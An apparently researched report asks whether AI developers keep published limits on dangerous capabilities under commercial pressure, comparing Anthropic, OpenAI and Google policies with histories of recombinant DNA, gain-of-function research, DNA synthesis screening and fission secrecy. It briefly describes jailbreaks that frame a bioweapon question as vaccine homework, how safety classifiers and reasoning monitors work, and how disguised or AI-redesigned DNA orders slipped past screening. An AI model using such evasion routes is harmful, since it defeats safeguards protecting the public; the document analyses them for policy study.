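# Whether AI developers keep published restrictions on dangerous capabilities under commercial pressure

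## What do AI developers publish about what their models will refuse?

AI developers are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. The best known, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), all publish limits on what their models may do. A published restriction is a developer's statement that its models will not do something, such as help with a cyberattack, or that it will not release or sell them under certain conditions. Developers mostly write these limits themselves and can change them. They also depend on customers, some of whom want fewer limits. These include virologists whose questions set off a safeguard, security firms that attack their clients' networks for practice, armies and police forces.

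The limits can hinder customers who intend no harm, because much of virology and software security is dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Someone designing a vaccine and someone designing a weapon would both want to know which mutations let a virus evade the immune system. In July 2025 OpenAI set up ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks on its own, to refuse prompts that might help someone make a bioweapon. Fortune (2025) pointed out that the same capabilities could also lead to life-saving medical breakthroughs.

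The overlap is even greater in software security, because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. In early testing, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, a model from autumn 2026, found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world, according to BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks*. Google said earlier leading models had missed it. The same finding can help the software's maker write a fix or help a thief access patients' personal data.

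### One request, six layers

If someone asks a chatbot how to make a respiratory virus spread more easily, whether they get help depends on up to six layers of restriction. The developer controls each layer separately.

A usage policy is the part of the customer's terms that lists forbidden uses. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the latest revision of its policy on 8 October 2026 and that it took effect on 12 November. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy* with OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

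| Developer | Date of version | On biological weapons | On cyberattacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | In force 12 November 2026 | No changing of agents to "adjust or optimize their lethality, transmissibility, virulence" | No finding or exploiting of vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner" |
| OpenAI | In force 20 November 2026 | No "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | No "malicious or abusive cyber activity" |
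| Google | 17 December 2024 | No mention by name; no instructions for making "illegal or regulated substances" | No content that facilitates "phishing, or malware" |

The virus request breaks Anthropic's rule whatever its purpose. Read literally, the rule even covers weakening a virus to make a vaccine, since that also adjusts its virulence. OpenAI's wording clearly prohibits the request if the aim is a weapon, but less clearly if the aim is a vaccine. Google's list covers the request only if it counts as illegal activity or involves regulated substances, and Google adds that it may make exceptions on scientific grounds.

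Usage policies put duties on customers, while safety frameworks set out the safeguards a developer says it will apply when its models reach dangerous capability levels. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published on 17 April, a model reaches the biology threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help, beyond what they could do without generative AI, to cause additional harm "at severe scale". The cyber threshold is similar, for help with high-impact attacks. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework, quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), rates a model "High" for biology if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI says it won't deploy a model at that level until safeguards have sufficiently minimised the risk. Anthropic's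 equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.3, dated 26 May (Anthropic, 2026), changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such frameworks in December 2025. All twelve described safeguards for released models, and nine set conditions for halting a release.

Developers apply a safety framework months before anyone asks the model the virus question, to decide whether it needs strong biology safeguards at all. That decision leaves room for judgment. Google writes that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis". *Gemini 4 Argon*, by the blogger thezvi, notes that the summary of Argon's assessment could not rule out various thresholds. Google may also take rivals into account. If comparable public models have few safeguards, it can conclude that releasing its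 own adds little risk. This is reasonable as a point about marginal risk, but it also means that the strength of Google's restriction depends partly on its least careful competitor.

Developers also publish descriptions of how their models behave. Some write long documents on how a model should weigh difficult requests, and most describe refusals in launch announcements and safety reports. Developers get models to refuse, or decline to carry out a request, mainly by training them. According to BOL News, Google said it had built Argon to refuse requests for help with a cyberattack or with making a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* summarises Google's internal evaluations, in which the model blocked more prompts about such weapons than its predecessors did. So the person asking about the virus will probably get a refusal. They may then try a jailbreak,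 a rewording meant to trick the model into answering, perhaps by presenting the question as homework for a vaccine course.

For that reason developers add safety classifiers instead of relying on the model's own judgment. These are smaller AI systems that check requests or answers and block or reroute those they flag as dangerous. Anthropic described a design for them in a non-binding plan in October 2024. One classifier checks the request, and another scores the answer as the model writes it, so the product can cut it off partway. Afterwards a lightweight model scans the conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one, and staff use the jailbreaks they find to retrain the classifiers. Google's real-time protections for Argon are similar. They check the request in its context, use internal components to look for danger in inputs that seem harmless, and continuously monitor the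 model's reasoning.

When a classifier flags the virus question, the product can stop the exchange or fall back to an older, less capable model. With a fallback, the user still gets a reply, but from a model less able to help with the dangerous part. The classifier will sometimes flag a harmless request (a false positive), so a student asking how flu spreads between birds may be refused or get a weaker answer.

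*Risky Business*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that OpenAI's research on ChatGPT Agent suggested that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated questions. A developer that monitors whole accounts can therefore notice a pattern that a check on one message would miss. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns a 2025 product, and a more capable model might need fewer exchanges.

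Trusted access programmes give vetted customers a model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic runs one for the life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the Fairwind Program, which gave vetted cyber defenders access to Argon about two weeks before the public. In its 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and the benefit of their work. A verified university virologist, for example, may get answers that the classifiers would withhold from an unverified user. But according to Anthropic, verification adjusts the safeguards and does not lift the ban on making viruses more transmissible. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow the company to impose extra conditions on participants and suspend their access.

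Finally, developers can loosen or tighten their rules in contracts with individual customers. Anthropic says it may agree with certain government customers to "tailor use restrictions" to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. OpenAI may grant specific partners case-by-case exceptions. A government biodefence laboratory could in principle negotiate terms that let someone ask the virus question and get an answer. But for models it designates "Covered Models", Anthropic requires customers to let it keep and review their inputs and outputs for safety, even where it had promised them otherwise.

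### Capabilities and purposes

The ban on help with the virus restricts a dangerous capability, because the developer wants nobody, or nobody outside a vetted group, to get that kind of output. Other restrictions concern what a customer uses the model for. Anthropic forbids using Claude to track people without their consent, to suggest whom the police should investigate or arrest, or to develop software for aiming or firing weapons. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* lists arming drones among the activities that the November 2026 revision names explicitly. According to La Opinión, Anthropic added the detail after people tried to use its models to write instructions and control software for weapons.

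OpenAI does not allow customers to use its services for "national security, law enforcement, or intelligence purposes without our review and approval". Approved customers must still follow its ban on mass domestic surveillance.

It is much easier to check whether a developer keeps a capability restriction. Someone with an account can send the virus question, read the answer, and send it again after the next release. But OpenAI forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and Anthropic forbids attempts to bypass its guardrails without its authorisation, so a careful outside tester may need the developer's consent. Developers also run versions of this test themselves.

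No such test works for most purpose restrictions. A model can sort a million messages by sender and place in the same way for a bank whose customers agreed to fraud checks and for a police force that had no one's consent. Anthropic's rules allow only the first use, and the messages may not show which use it is. The evidence has to come from contracts, official statements, leaks and lawsuits. Contracts are often secret, so a purpose restriction can lapse without any visible change in the product.

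Some restrictions are hard to classify. Whether a request to find a software flaw counts as hacking depends on whether the system's owner has given permission, which the conversation alone can't establish. For this reason, Anthropic exempts authorised security research and offers verification to people whose work its cyber safeguards would otherwise block. OpenAI's restriction on weapons covers both a homemade pathogen and an army's purchase of conventional arms, and evidence that settles one case does little to settle the other.

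### What it means to keep a restriction

A developer can keep a restriction in one respect and abandon it in another, so four things need checking: whether the text remains in place, whether the developer has added exceptions, whether the product applies the restriction, and whether a breach has consequences.

Readers can check whether a developer has kept its published restrictions by comparing versions of its policy. OpenAI's wording on weapons is the same in its November 2026 policy as in *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025. Anthropic's November 2026 revision dropped a blanket ban on personalised targeting of voters but still forbade deceptive targeting. Only a weakening counts as a failure, because developers also revise their policies to tighten them, as Anthropic did in August 2025 when it added a section on hacking. A company could fail this check and pass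 all the others by deleting its sentence on viruses while leaving every classifier running. A person asking about a virus would notice no difference that day, but outsiders could no longer hold the company to that sentence if it later made the classifiers less strict.

Exceptions need more care, because some are part of the restriction from the start. Anthropic's allowance for authorised security research is one of these, and anybody can read it and see where it ends. An open-ended power to make exceptions is different, because each use exempts another customer from the restriction. Anthropic had already reserved the power to tailor government contracts in its *Usage Policy* (2024), so a contract signed under it since then would not show up in a comparison of policy texts. A restriction can therefore fail through exceptions alone. A private agreement can lift the limit for one large customer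 even while the policy stays the same, the public product refuses the virus question, and people who abuse the product lose their accounts.

Conversely, a product may answer requests that the company's policy prohibits for every customer. This can happen if a classifier misses the virus question when it is framed as homework, or if the company protects its chatbot better than the interface it sells to software developers. Changing how a company checks its customers also alters its chances of finding a breach, even if its bans stay the same. In November 2022, for example, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their applications and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring, according to its changelog.

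The policies are fairly specific about consequences for customers. Anthropic may warn them, slow down or limit their use, or suspend or terminate their access, though it says that being blocked is not by itself a violation. OpenAI says it revokes access when it detects people trying to plan violence. Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict the accounts of repeat offenders, who can appeal, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. If a product blocks the virus question every time but the person asking still has the account after fifty attempts, the restriction fails only on consequences, because that person can keep looking for a wording that works.

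The usage policies contain no matching penalties for the developer. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework and voluntarily disclosed several shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. It had finished one round of model evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval to six months, on the grounds that rushing makes testing worse. That reasoning may well be right, but the change loosened the requirement Anthropic had missed. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, adds an outside obligation by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

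## How were limits on dangerous biology research relaxed or enforced?

Biologists began publishing limits on their own dangerous work in 1974. They relaxed some within a decade, and the US government made others a condition of research funding. Companies that make DNA to order have kept a voluntary limit for almost twenty years, though they complain that it costs them business.

### Recombinant DNA

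By the early 1970s, biologists could use enzymes to cut DNA from viruses and bacteria, join pieces not found together in nature, and put the result into a living microbe. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* calls this technique, known as recombinant DNA, the most far-reaching advance in molecular biology up to that time. The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. An altered strain might conceivably escape and carry a tumour virus's genes, or antibiotic resistance, into people.

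In April 1974 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, met seven colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to discuss the dangers of recombinant DNA research. That July the group published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to hold off from certain experiments until an international conference had assessed the hazards. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these experiments involved animal tumour viruses or would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

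Berg's group could not punish anyone, and many scientists protested. Yet everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first in the history of science. It was probably easy to keep because it covered a narrow set of experiments that few laboratories could do, the conference gave it an end date, and nobody was yet selling anything made with the technique.

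The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar in California, with about 150 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists. The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments they suspected were more dangerous. Botelho notes that scholars who study science as a social institution have long criticised Asilomar as insular self-regulation. Their criticism has some merit, since most of the people deciding which risks counted wanted to do the experiments. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda.

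The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biology, turned the Asilomar scheme into guidelines in June 1976. NIH set physical and biological containment requirements for each type of experiment. Physical containment ranged from an ordinary laboratory bench with basic precautions to sealed rooms like those used for the deadliest germs. For biological containment, riskier experiments had to use a host strain so weakened that it would die outside the laboratory. NIH also banned a few kinds of experiment.

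Committees at each university checked recombinant DNA research, and an NIH advisory committee dealt with the harder questions. A scientist who broke the rules could lose their grant. In 1981, NIH withdrew some of its funding from Martin Cline, a Los Angeles haematologist who had treated two patients abroad the year before with cells altered by recombinant DNA, without his university's approval.

Companies could legally do experiments for which a university biologist would have lost their grant. NIH funds research but has no general power to regulate it, so its guidelines bound only the researchers it funded. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines for their own grant holders. In July 1976 Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy urged President Ford to make sure that all sectors followed them. Members of Congress then proposed bills to cover private industry, but none became law. NIH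 invited companies to submit their plans voluntarily, but companies worried about revealing trade secrets.

NIH first loosened the guidelines at the end of 1978, after long delays, and did so again in 1980. Further changes came quickly, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little beyond ordinary laboratory practice or a local committee's approval. But in 1982 NIH rejected a proposal to make the guidelines voluntary even for grant holders, and adopted a simpler mandatory version.

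One explanation is that scientists had learned the risk was low. Nobody had measured it when NIH wrote the first version of its guidelines. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and broadly agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not accidentally become a germ that causes epidemics. NIH scientists then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

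The historian Susan Wright, in *Molecular Politics*, instead stresses commercial and political interests, including a "new commercial ethos" in the field around 1980. The timing fits her account. Genentech, the first well-known genetic engineering company, was founded in 1976 and sold shares to the public in 1980, the year the US Supreme Court allowed patents on living organisms. University biologists acquired shares in companies and worked for them as consultants, and a government that favored deregulation took office in 1981.

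Safety evidence and commercial pressure seem to explain the relaxation of different rules. The evidence is good for small experiments with the weakened laboratory strain, and NIH would probably have relaxed the rules on those even without an industry. It is weaker for other hosts and for large volumes. The 1976 guidelines restricted many experiments to ten litres of culture, which is too little for making insulin to sell, and NIH began granting companies exceptions around the end of the decade. Commercial pressure better explains those exceptions, because tests on a few mice could not have settled whether industrial vats were safe.

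Other industrialised countries relaxed their rules at about the same time. Because they were competing for the same industry, the timing doesn't show whether they were responding to shared evidence or to commercial pressure. Nobody has traced an epidemic to the experiments NIH freed from control, and the precautions probably delayed research by no more than two or three years. In hindsight the relaxation looks justified, even if some of the people pressing for it had money at stake.

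### Experiments that make pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe a new or stronger ability, such as spreading through the air. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, each produced a form of H5N1 bird flu that could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government's biosecurity advisers first recommended that the journals leave out key details, then changed their minds, and both papers appeared in 2012.

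In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, announced a voluntary 60-day halt to this kind of work. As in 1974, they could enforce it only through each other's disapproval, and they kept to it. The halt lasted a year because governments took longer than expected to settle their conditions. The researchers ended it in January 2013, arguing that a similar virus might emerge in nature and that the work would help countries prepare. But they said scientists in the United States, or working elsewhere with US money, should wait for the US government's new funding rules, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the following month.

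The US government imposed the next pause in October 2014, after a summer in which federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. The White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It asked privately funded researchers to pause too, and it let agencies make exceptions for work urgently needed for public health or national security. NIH later allowed several of the halted projects to resume.

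The effect of the pause depended heavily on who decided which experiments it covered. In 2016 NIH asked EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, whether its experiments fell under the pause. EcoHealth argued that they didn't, and NIH agreed on condition that the researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than ten times better than the original. In 2021 NIH said EcoHealth had failed to report such a result promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. In January 2025, long after the experiments, HHS barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years.

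In December 2017, HHS replaced the funding pause with a review process in which a panel of officials would weigh a proposal's risks and benefits before the department funded it. Researchers could again get money for this work, and HHS approved the two flu teams' projects. The panel reviewed only a handful of proposals, partly because funding agencies decided which ones to refer.

A broader policy published in May 2024 was meant to tighten these limits, but it never came into operation. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* gives its starting date as 6 May 2025, and universities had prepared for it. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that told officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and suspended federal funding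 for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the White House justified the order's new enforcement provisions by accusing researchers of using "subjective interpretation" of earlier policies to evade oversight.

The replacement came more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July, according to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026). Earlier rules depended on a limited list of pathogens, but the new definition covers any biological agent if the research has a substantial risk of producing one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making the agent more transmissible, helping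 it evade vaccines, and recreating an extinct agent.

The government will not fund research that meets this definition. A new independent panel must first review proposals for research that could meet it. The distinction is hard to apply because both categories use the same seven outcomes and differ in how likely the outcome is. Under a footnote, the benefit of developing medical treatments should also be weighed against the harm. Scientists will therefore still have to interpret the rule, even though the White House's complaint was about interpretation.

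The biggest change is in the consequences of interpreting the definition dishonestly. The lead scientist must attest in writing whether the proposal falls under the definition, and the university must certify the answer. The panel may audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly falls under the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or a whole institution that violates the rules can lose current federal funding and up to five years of future life sciences funding. The government also treats compliance as material to its payments, which makes fraud claims possible.

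Some experts doubt this is an improvement. One told Infection Control Today (2026) that existing safeguards already supported safe science, and asked what gap another committee would fill and who would choose its members. It is too early to judge, because agencies have until January 2027 to write their detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension continues until they finish it and the review system is in place.

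The gap from 1976 remains but is narrower. A university that takes federal life sciences money must now report its privately funded work of this kind every year. An institution that takes none is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, and is warned that refusing may affect its chances of getting federal funding later. Stopping all such research would take further legislation, according to the policy's first footnote. The policy covers purely computational work only if a foreign country, institution or person of concern is involved. Otherwise, it doesn't prohibit designing a dangerous virus on a computer, though it may prohibit using the design in a federally funded laboratory.

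Commercial pressure was much weaker here than in recombinant DNA because these experiments had few paying customers. The scientists who wanted to continue cited public health and academic freedom, and after the COVID-19 pandemic they faced politicians who wanted the work stopped. That may be why the rules became stricter, despite the relaxations of 2013 and 2017. Because commercial pressure was weak, this history is limited evidence about what happens when a restriction reduces a company's sales.

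### DNA made to order

Companies that make synthetic DNA lose sales when they refuse dangerous orders. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. Most orders are for ordinary research. But in 2002, scientists in New York announced that they had built infectious poliovirus from its published sequence, which showed that someone could use synthetic DNA to recreate a dangerous virus without a sample.

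Companies therefore screen orders by comparing the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it matches, they check who the customer is and why they want it. For most of this history, no law required screening. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to companies such as Blue Heron Biotech, which tested early screening software after the 2001 anthrax attacks.

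Seven DNA companies formed a consortium in 2006 to reduce misuse and to lobby for sensible regulation before something went wrong. They acted partly out of fear of a bad law. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make smallpox virus without authorisation. The law defined the virus so broadly that the definition arguably included the harmless relative used as a vaccine. DNA companies worried that filling a routine order might help someone commit a serious felony.

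Embarrassment was another reason for DNA companies to check their orders. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name and a London house address to buy a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA. The purchase showed that many companies weren't checking, but it showed little about how easily anyone could make smallpox, because it was a single order for a tiny fragment of a very large genome. Epstein and colleagues think companies probably took it as a warning about the bad publicity they would all get if someone used mail-order DNA to cause harm.

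In 2009 the DNA synthesis industry came close to settling on a weaker screening standard, in a dispute that *Nature* called a "standards war". A German-led association had drafted a code under which human experts would examine suspicious matches. Expert review was expensive, and falling DNA prices left less revenue from each order to pay for it. Two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed instead to check orders automatically against a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep updating. This would be faster and cheaper but would miss more.

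The cheaper standard's sponsors withdrew it within about two months, after critics pointed out that it was less effective than what many companies were already doing. In November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined three other companies in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol was very close to the German-led code. Members had to screen every order, have an expert review possible pathogen sequences, and then accept the order, investigate the customer further or refuse. They also had to keep records for eight years. The US government was about to publish its own draft guidance, which probably gave the companies a reason to look responsible.

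That guidance, finalised in 2010, was voluntary even for scientists with federal grants, and some companies considered it less demanding than their existing practices. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute found widespread compliance. In 2017 the consortium tightened its protocol's rules on customers, and members promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine research institutions. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), by the American engineering biology organisation EBRC, reports the consortium's suggestion that its members hold about 80 percent of the world's DNA synthesis capacity. It adds that nobody knows what share of DNA is screened.

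All this time, the relative cost of screening was rising. The Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out that as DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up a larger share of the cost of providing it. Software can handle most orders, but an expert has to review the doubtful ones, and their salary doesn't fall with the price of DNA. Harmless orders that resemble dangerous ones add to this cost.

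Turning customers away costs even more. Gammack heads a DNA company that screens its orders. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, he writes that screening delays some orders and occasionally means refusing revenue, while "providers that skip screening may win the order". He has an interest in rules that would burden his competitors, but the largest published test of the industry found much the same problem.

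In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) report placing orders with 38 providers for pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, which killed about 50 million people. They also ordered pieces of the gene for the poison ricin from some of these providers. Each piece was legal to buy. The researchers disguised the orders lightly enough that a provider following the US guidance of the time should have noticed. They used a pseudonym and the office address of a non-profit with no laboratory. Esvelt (2024) told the US Senate that the FBI had approved the test.

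Thirty-six of the 38 providers shipped DNA to the customer. Only one asked for third-party evidence that the customer was entitled to the DNA, because that provider had spotted the ricin sequence. It shipped the influenza pieces without comment.

The IGSC called the study misleading. According to Epstein and colleagues, it said that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories, and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If a company recognised the DNA and reasonably concluded that the buyer was a legitimate scientist, its screening worked. Edison and colleagues say their test could not distinguish companies that missed the sequences from companies that noticed them and chose not to check. The figure of 36 out of 38 therefore measures how often someone could obtain the pieces under those conditions, not how often the software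 failed.

The results of a follow-up test are harder to dismiss. Several weeks after law enforcement was due to have spoken to the companies, the researchers ordered influenza DNA from eight US providers outside the IGSC, this time without disguising it. All eight shipped it without verifying the buyer's identity or asking for authorisation. The sample is small and excludes IGSC members, but these are the companies a determined buyer would look for.

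Several IGSC members gave the researchers a different account of the first test. They said they had detected the sequences and shipped them because each piece was legal and harmless by itself, and they had no way of knowing what the customer had bought elsewhere. They also said that if they held up a legal order to ask for authorisation, the customer would go to a less careful competitor.

This helps explain why voluntary screening lasted so long and still failed. A company loses little by refusing an obviously dangerous order, because such orders are rare, the law may forbid supplying them, and a disaster would ruin its reputation. But when it questions a legal order, it loses the customer immediately, while the benefit of preventing misuse is spread over the whole industry and the public. Even a careful company has little to gain from acting alone if the buyer can get the same DNA from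 another supplier.

Evidence from France supports this. Edison and colleagues report that adoption of screening tools rose markedly among providers serving French researchers after the French government publicised in 2024 that its rules on dangerous pathogens covered some DNA fragments. These providers had earlier declined even free tools. The increase is informative because it occurred specifically among providers exposed to the French rules. But Edison and colleagues campaign for regulation and helped to develop one of the free tools, and their article gives no figures for the change. The French rules also do not cover some fragments.

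Other weaknesses are technical and would remain even if every company wanted to screen. In October 2025 researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations showed that proteins redesigned with AI could get past some screening tools. Epstein and colleagues report that the team also developed a software patch, after which the tools flagged all but 3 percent of the malicious orders. Edison and colleagues' test of the eight companies did not lead to a similar repair, because the companies had no reason to fix what they could already have detected.

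Many companies now want the government to make screening compulsory. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) call such support from an industry relatively rare. They also warn that large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, so a badly designed mandate could protect large companies from competition. Companies may support a mandate for both safety and commercial advantage. Requiring rivals to pay for screening benefits a company that already does, but it also removes the competitive disadvantage of screening voluntarily.

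The US government moved slowly towards requiring screening, then reversed course. Its 2024 framework would have required federally funded scientists to buy only from providers that screened, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, the executive order that replaced the gain-of-function policy also gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, some researchers told Epstein and colleagues that they didn't know which guidelines applied.

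The White House finally issued a new policy on screening DNA orders on 5 November 2026, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) summarises in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). Recipients of federal life sciences money will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The 2024 framework let suppliers vouch for themselves, but NIST will now test them by placing trial orders. The policy also requires desktop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory to block jobs that a verified screener has not authorised.

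Researchers who break the rules risk losing their funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's part depends on funding from Congress. More importantly, the policy does not bind private buyers. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but one with only private customers does not have to change anything, and NTI says such suppliers have little reason to pay for screening.

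Bills in both houses of Congress would close that gap. The Senate bill, introduced in January 2026, would have the Commerce Department require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, published in GEN as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Neither bill had passed when NTI wrote on 12 November.

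California acted first, and its governor signed a gene synthesis law on 30 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026). The version analysed in June in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026) barred manufacturers from making or selling desktop DNA machines in the state unless they followed the 2024 federal framework, which Washington had decided to replace.

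Rules elsewhere range from advice to proposed fines, as the table shows. The entries for Britain, the European Union and New Zealand come from Mehta and Hopkins.

| Place | Rule on screening | Whom it binds | State of the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Buy only from certified suppliers | Recipients of federal life sciences money | Issued November 2026, in full force October 2027 |
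| France | Controls on some DNA from listed pathogens | Providers, with criminal liability | In force |
| Britain | Guidance for sellers and users | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published October 2024 |
| European Union | Mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of annual global revenue | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA there | Proposed December 2025, adoption expected in 2027 |
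| New Zealand | Mandatory screening | Private companies as well as public bodies | Bill stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms |

A country with a large market can get foreign suppliers to follow its rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of synthetic DNA purchases, and they argue that foreign suppliers will screen to keep them. Big Chinese providers such as BGI have already joined the IGSC, although China has no national screening rules. This incentive should work well for suppliers that want American customers, but it gives no leverage over a company content to sell only at home. Edison and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese providers hold 40 percent of the global market, but they tested none of those providers.

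Even supporters of screening are unsure how long it will remain effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds this work, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) welcomed the November policy. They hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of companies will screen both orders and customers. But they also say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because of new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces, and that AI agents may make many current methods inadequate without further patches. Sentinel is starting a programme to complement screening, which will first look at securing contract laboratories, automated laboratories and materials such as live pathogens. The three are prepared to give screening lower priority if it becomes less robust than they had hoped.

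## How were limits on cryptography and nuclear physics relaxed or enforced?

In 1939, physicists tried to keep dangerous findings out of print. The first attempt failed because one research group refused to join, but a second succeeded a year later. In cryptography, the US government pressed for limits, and many researchers and software companies resisted.

### Fission papers

In January 1939 physicists learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus (fission). If each split released enough new neutrons to split more nuclei, the resulting chain reaction might run a power station or set off a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction since 1933. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a group in Paris, that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything.

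According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, the letter made little impression. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot about his own fission work without mentioning secrecy. Joliot received no cable, and in March the French team published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. Fermi disliked secrecy, but he gave way to Szilard and another refugee, Edward Teller, and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers. Szilard's friends then cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would hold them until publication seemed safe. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists supported the plan, and a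 competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

Joliot refused to join the pact in early April. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American journal had published before everyone had joined. Weart found that Joliot also refused because he believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. His group doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that only two refugees seemed to be promoting. They also feared that if others published first, they would struggle to raise money for industrial nuclear power.

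The plan to withhold results ended because one group, the French, refused to join. Szilard had wanted to continue without them, arguing that they would change their minds once they saw that Columbia could read their results but they couldn't read Columbia's. Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had to decide, concluded that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers went to print.

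Szilard was right that an important fact, the number of neutrons each fission releases, was still unpublished. Joliot's group published an estimate of three to four on 22 April (the true figure is about 2.5). The paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. One warned the British government, and others wrote to two German ministries. Germany would probably have started a uranium project eventually, since its own chemists had discovered fission, but the French paper seems to have led it to start sooner.

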